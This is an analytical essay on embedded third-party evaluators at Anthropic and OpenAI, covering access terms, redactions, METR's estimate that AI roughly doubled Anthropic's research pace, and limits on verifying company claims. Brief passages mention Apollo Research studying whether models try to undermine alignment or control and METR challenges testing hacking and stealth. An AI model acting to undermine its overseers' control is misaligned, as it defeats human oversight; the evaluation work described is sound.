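In summer 2025 Anthropic drafted a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might do serious harm of their own accord, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed drafts with and without the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. Anthropic also gave METR non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic decided which documents to share, but METR could choose what to ask. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

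METR used similar access for two more reviews in 2026. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic had supplied a private supplement containing an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence in the supplement out of the public report.

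METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week early but had no right to approve. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

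On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. The six METR staff, known as embedded evaluators, received company equipment and office space. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) described their access to internal tools as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It does have a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) described this right as covering certain sensitive findings.

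Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted evaluators to see safety information the public could not, because some of it could help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gave evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

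OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate scope for each. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

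METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though it accepts access and free tokens. Its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million over six months. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

### The pledge in the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI had also made a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic described it as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge sets no minimum for what the evaluators may see or publish, so a company could keep it by letting one evaluator examine one model for a week.

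OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this was plausibly true. He objected that Altman had gone further on 12 September by promising evaluators the same level of access as employees, and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention this promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

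Transluce can learn a lot about OpenAI's alignment tests in six weeks, but its remit gives it no obvious reason to read the minutes of a meeting about whether to release a model. Those minutes could help outsiders check a claim of restraint, and an evaluator with an employee's access might come across them while looking for something else.

### What METR published on 5 November

METR's most detailed account from inside a company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It doesn't address why Anthropic has withheld any model, but it relies on data about models that the public cannot use.

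*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Most of this was before Anthropic announced the new access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from the different stages of training, the computing power used for each stage, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

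METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared growth in the score since October 2025 with growth over the previous year and a half, and then made a broader judgment using the rest of the evidence:

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
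| The same, across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's models improved as much in twelve months as they previously would have in about 23. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the speed rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase, and other causes, such as more staff or computing power, for the remaining 0.2.

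The range in the second row is wide enough to include almost no acceleration. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

### What a reader can still check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and report whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

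A reader can therefore check METR's reasoning from the published figures and see how much the result changes with the method. The report also reveals the scores of internal models, which outsiders could not have found from released models alone. Mowshowitz argued that someone who looked only at the public models could see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The internal models' scores contradict that account. Readers have to trust METR and Anthropic about those scores, but they no longer have only the developer's word that the models exist.

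They can check much less of the estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz took the report to imply that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A reader who saw all the evidence might therefore disagree with METR.

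Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher giving her own view, had raised this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because there were no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check a company's books in private because other accountants would apply much the same rules. But where experts still disagree about what the evidence means, a private verdict depends heavily on which experts the company invited.

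Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for an unredacted copy. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote in the reply that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to request the report in confidence by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can keep it confidential.

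The redactions are themselves a case of withholding, and as usual the motive is hard to determine. White wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. A company would remove details that could help its rivals whether it feared a dangerous race or simply wanted to stay ahead. Byrne thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. Anthropic's response to his second request will be more informative than the first refusal, because confidential disclosure to a committee would help rivals much less than publication.

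### Two versions of the same report

METR published a second document on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued the risk report in August and shown METR the private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

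*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

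The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out the company's doubts about which side of the line it was on. An outsider with only the public report could not have known about those doubts. Evaluators with inside access can compare a company's public statement with its private record and report when the two give different impressions, even if both are honest.

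### What access can settle about withholding

Evaluators with inside access can largely answer the first of the three questions about a claim of restraint, whether the capability existed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR assessed the most capable models that four companies showed it, using six sets of tests and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from breaking into METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, the models completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or stealth.

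Government testers sometimes get similar access. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure abilities that the safeguards block for customers. Someone who used such a version of Fable 5 would not have mistaken Anthropic's hidden limits for a lack of ability.

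Evaluators who work inside a company can also follow a model through its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses a great deal, because serious risks can arise while a company is already using a model internally. The argument applies to withholding as well. An evaluator who sees only the final version cannot tell whether a developer removed an ability shortly before the test, but access to earlier versions and the training records may make this possible.

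Internal records could also help with the second question, whether the company decided at the time to hold back. METR has had access to documents, data and staff, but its published reviews have covered risk and the speed of research. It has not tried to establish why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, or whether Anthropic was ready to begin pretraining when it announced a delay in November. Evaluators with enough access could look for capacity forecasts and release plans that would help answer those questions.

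Anthropic has already used outside reviewers to support a claim about Mythos Preview that it could not prove in public. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's sudden improvement, quotes the company's explanation that the improvement came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic said its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers involved, but that it could not publish details of the advance. It gave external reviewers more information, so they could judge better than the public whether the technical explanation made sense, although the researchers were still describing their own work.

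### Whether the model on show was the strongest

An evaluator can confirm that a company has a strong unreleased model by using it. Confirming that the company has nothing stronger is harder, for the same reason that the 1991 visitors to four Soviet institutes could not rule out a weapons laboratory elsewhere. METR's statement that companies gave it their "most capable internal model(s)" depends partly on the companies' honesty about which models those were.

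METR addressed this problem in several ways, none of which removes it. It asked each company for its most capable models, rather than whichever was about to be released. It collected information about how staff used AI and how fast the models were improving, which a company hiding a model would have to make consistent with the models it had shown. It also assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated, since a study cannot cover models finished after it ends.

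The later work at Anthropic made it even harder to hide a model. METR saw scores for several internal models, data on the computing power used in training, and forecasts for an unfinished model. A sizeable secret model would have required chips and staff time, so Anthropic would have had to keep it out of all these records and about fifteen interviews.

The more likely evaluators were to notice a hidden model if there was one, the more reassuring it is that they found none. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a much stronger model than the one it shows. If evaluators saw only what the company gave them, they might have a 10% chance of noticing such a model. If they then reported none, the outsider's estimate would fall only to about 18%. If they had an employee's access and a 70% chance of noticing it, the estimate would fall to about 7%.

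This assumes that the evaluators could report what they found. A company might redact any mention of a secret model as commercially sensitive. Under the terms of its November assessment, METR could still have disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions and that METR's own conclusions depended on them, but readers might not have known that the redacted item was a model.

The pilot in early 2026 had a larger gap, because any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. The public report names four participants, but readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew after METR found something embarrassing. METR disclosed this option and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It also noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without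 mention.

### Whether the recorded reason was the real one

Even complete access to a company's files would leave some doubt about its motives. People write memos knowing that colleagues, managers and sometimes lawyers will read them, so they may leave out a reason that would look bad. A release committee could record that it held back a model over concerns about hacking when everyone in the room knew the real reason was a shortage of chips.

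Staff may also write records differently if they expect evaluators to read them. The physicists at Farm Hall seem not to have known that anyone was listening, but staff at Anthropic know that METR has access inside the company. A manager who wants a decision to look principled can now write the minutes to make it look that way. Records from before October 2026 are less suspect for this reason, so the files on the April decision about Mythos Preview may be more revealing than those on any later decision. However, Anthropic had been sharing documents with METR since 2025, and its staff could have guessed that outsiders might ask for these files too.

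Interviews can fill some of the gaps, because an evaluator can ask several people separately why a decision was made and compare their answers. But employees have to feel free to talk. OpenAI's rules for its new assessors cover discussions with employees and attestation, a formal declaration that something is true. An employee who remembers that the company dismissed three safety researchers may still prefer to say little.

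If a model's dangers and a chip shortage were each enough to stop its release, even honest witnesses might disagree about which one decided it. An evaluator could establish that the company discussed both before making the decision, which would rule out after-the-fact justification, but might have no way to tell which mattered more.

### Who lets the evaluators in

The most basic objection to this kind of evidence is that the company can end the evaluators' access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had already declined to submit one model to Britain's AI Security Institute.

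METR wrote that it relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

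METR's record partly answers the concern that evaluators who criticize a company will lose access to it. In May, METR published its finding that Anthropic's report did not support the report's own conclusion, and by August it had more access to Anthropic than before. The November assessment is weaker evidence of METR's independence. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected such a large acceleration, but the finding supported Amodei's case for slowing down and made Anthropic look powerful two weeks before its shares began trading, so the company had little reason to resist it.

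Publicity also makes access harder to withdraw. A company could have left the early pilot without anyone noticing, but Anthropic has announced METR's arrival and would have to explain its departure. That pressure is limited, since Anthropic went ahead with its decision about the British institute even though it also made the news. Mandatory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, would not depend on an invitation in the same way.

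Gyges also objects to the choice of METR. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges took this information from METR's own disclosure, which counts in METR's favour but doesn't remove the conflict. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to refuse the job. A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a sympathetic one without asking for a favourable result.

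Few people outside AI companies know how to assess the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked or socialised with people inside. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help because a second evaluator without the same ties could run them again. OpenAI's use of four organisations also gives some protection, but less than it seems to, because each tests a different subject and they may never check one another's findings.

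Gyges's third complaint is that METR is too small. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the November assessment of a company with thousands of employees. That was enough for one well-defined question about the pace of research. Checking every claim of restraint would take far more people, so the evaluators would have to decide which claims to leave unexamined.

The objection about confidentiality is harder to answer, because some of the information would help competitors or attackers. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. Byrne's request for a confidential copy would do something similar in Britain, with the company's consent. In both cases a second group of outsiders would read the evidence, and unlike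 METR, they would not need Anthropic's permission to return.
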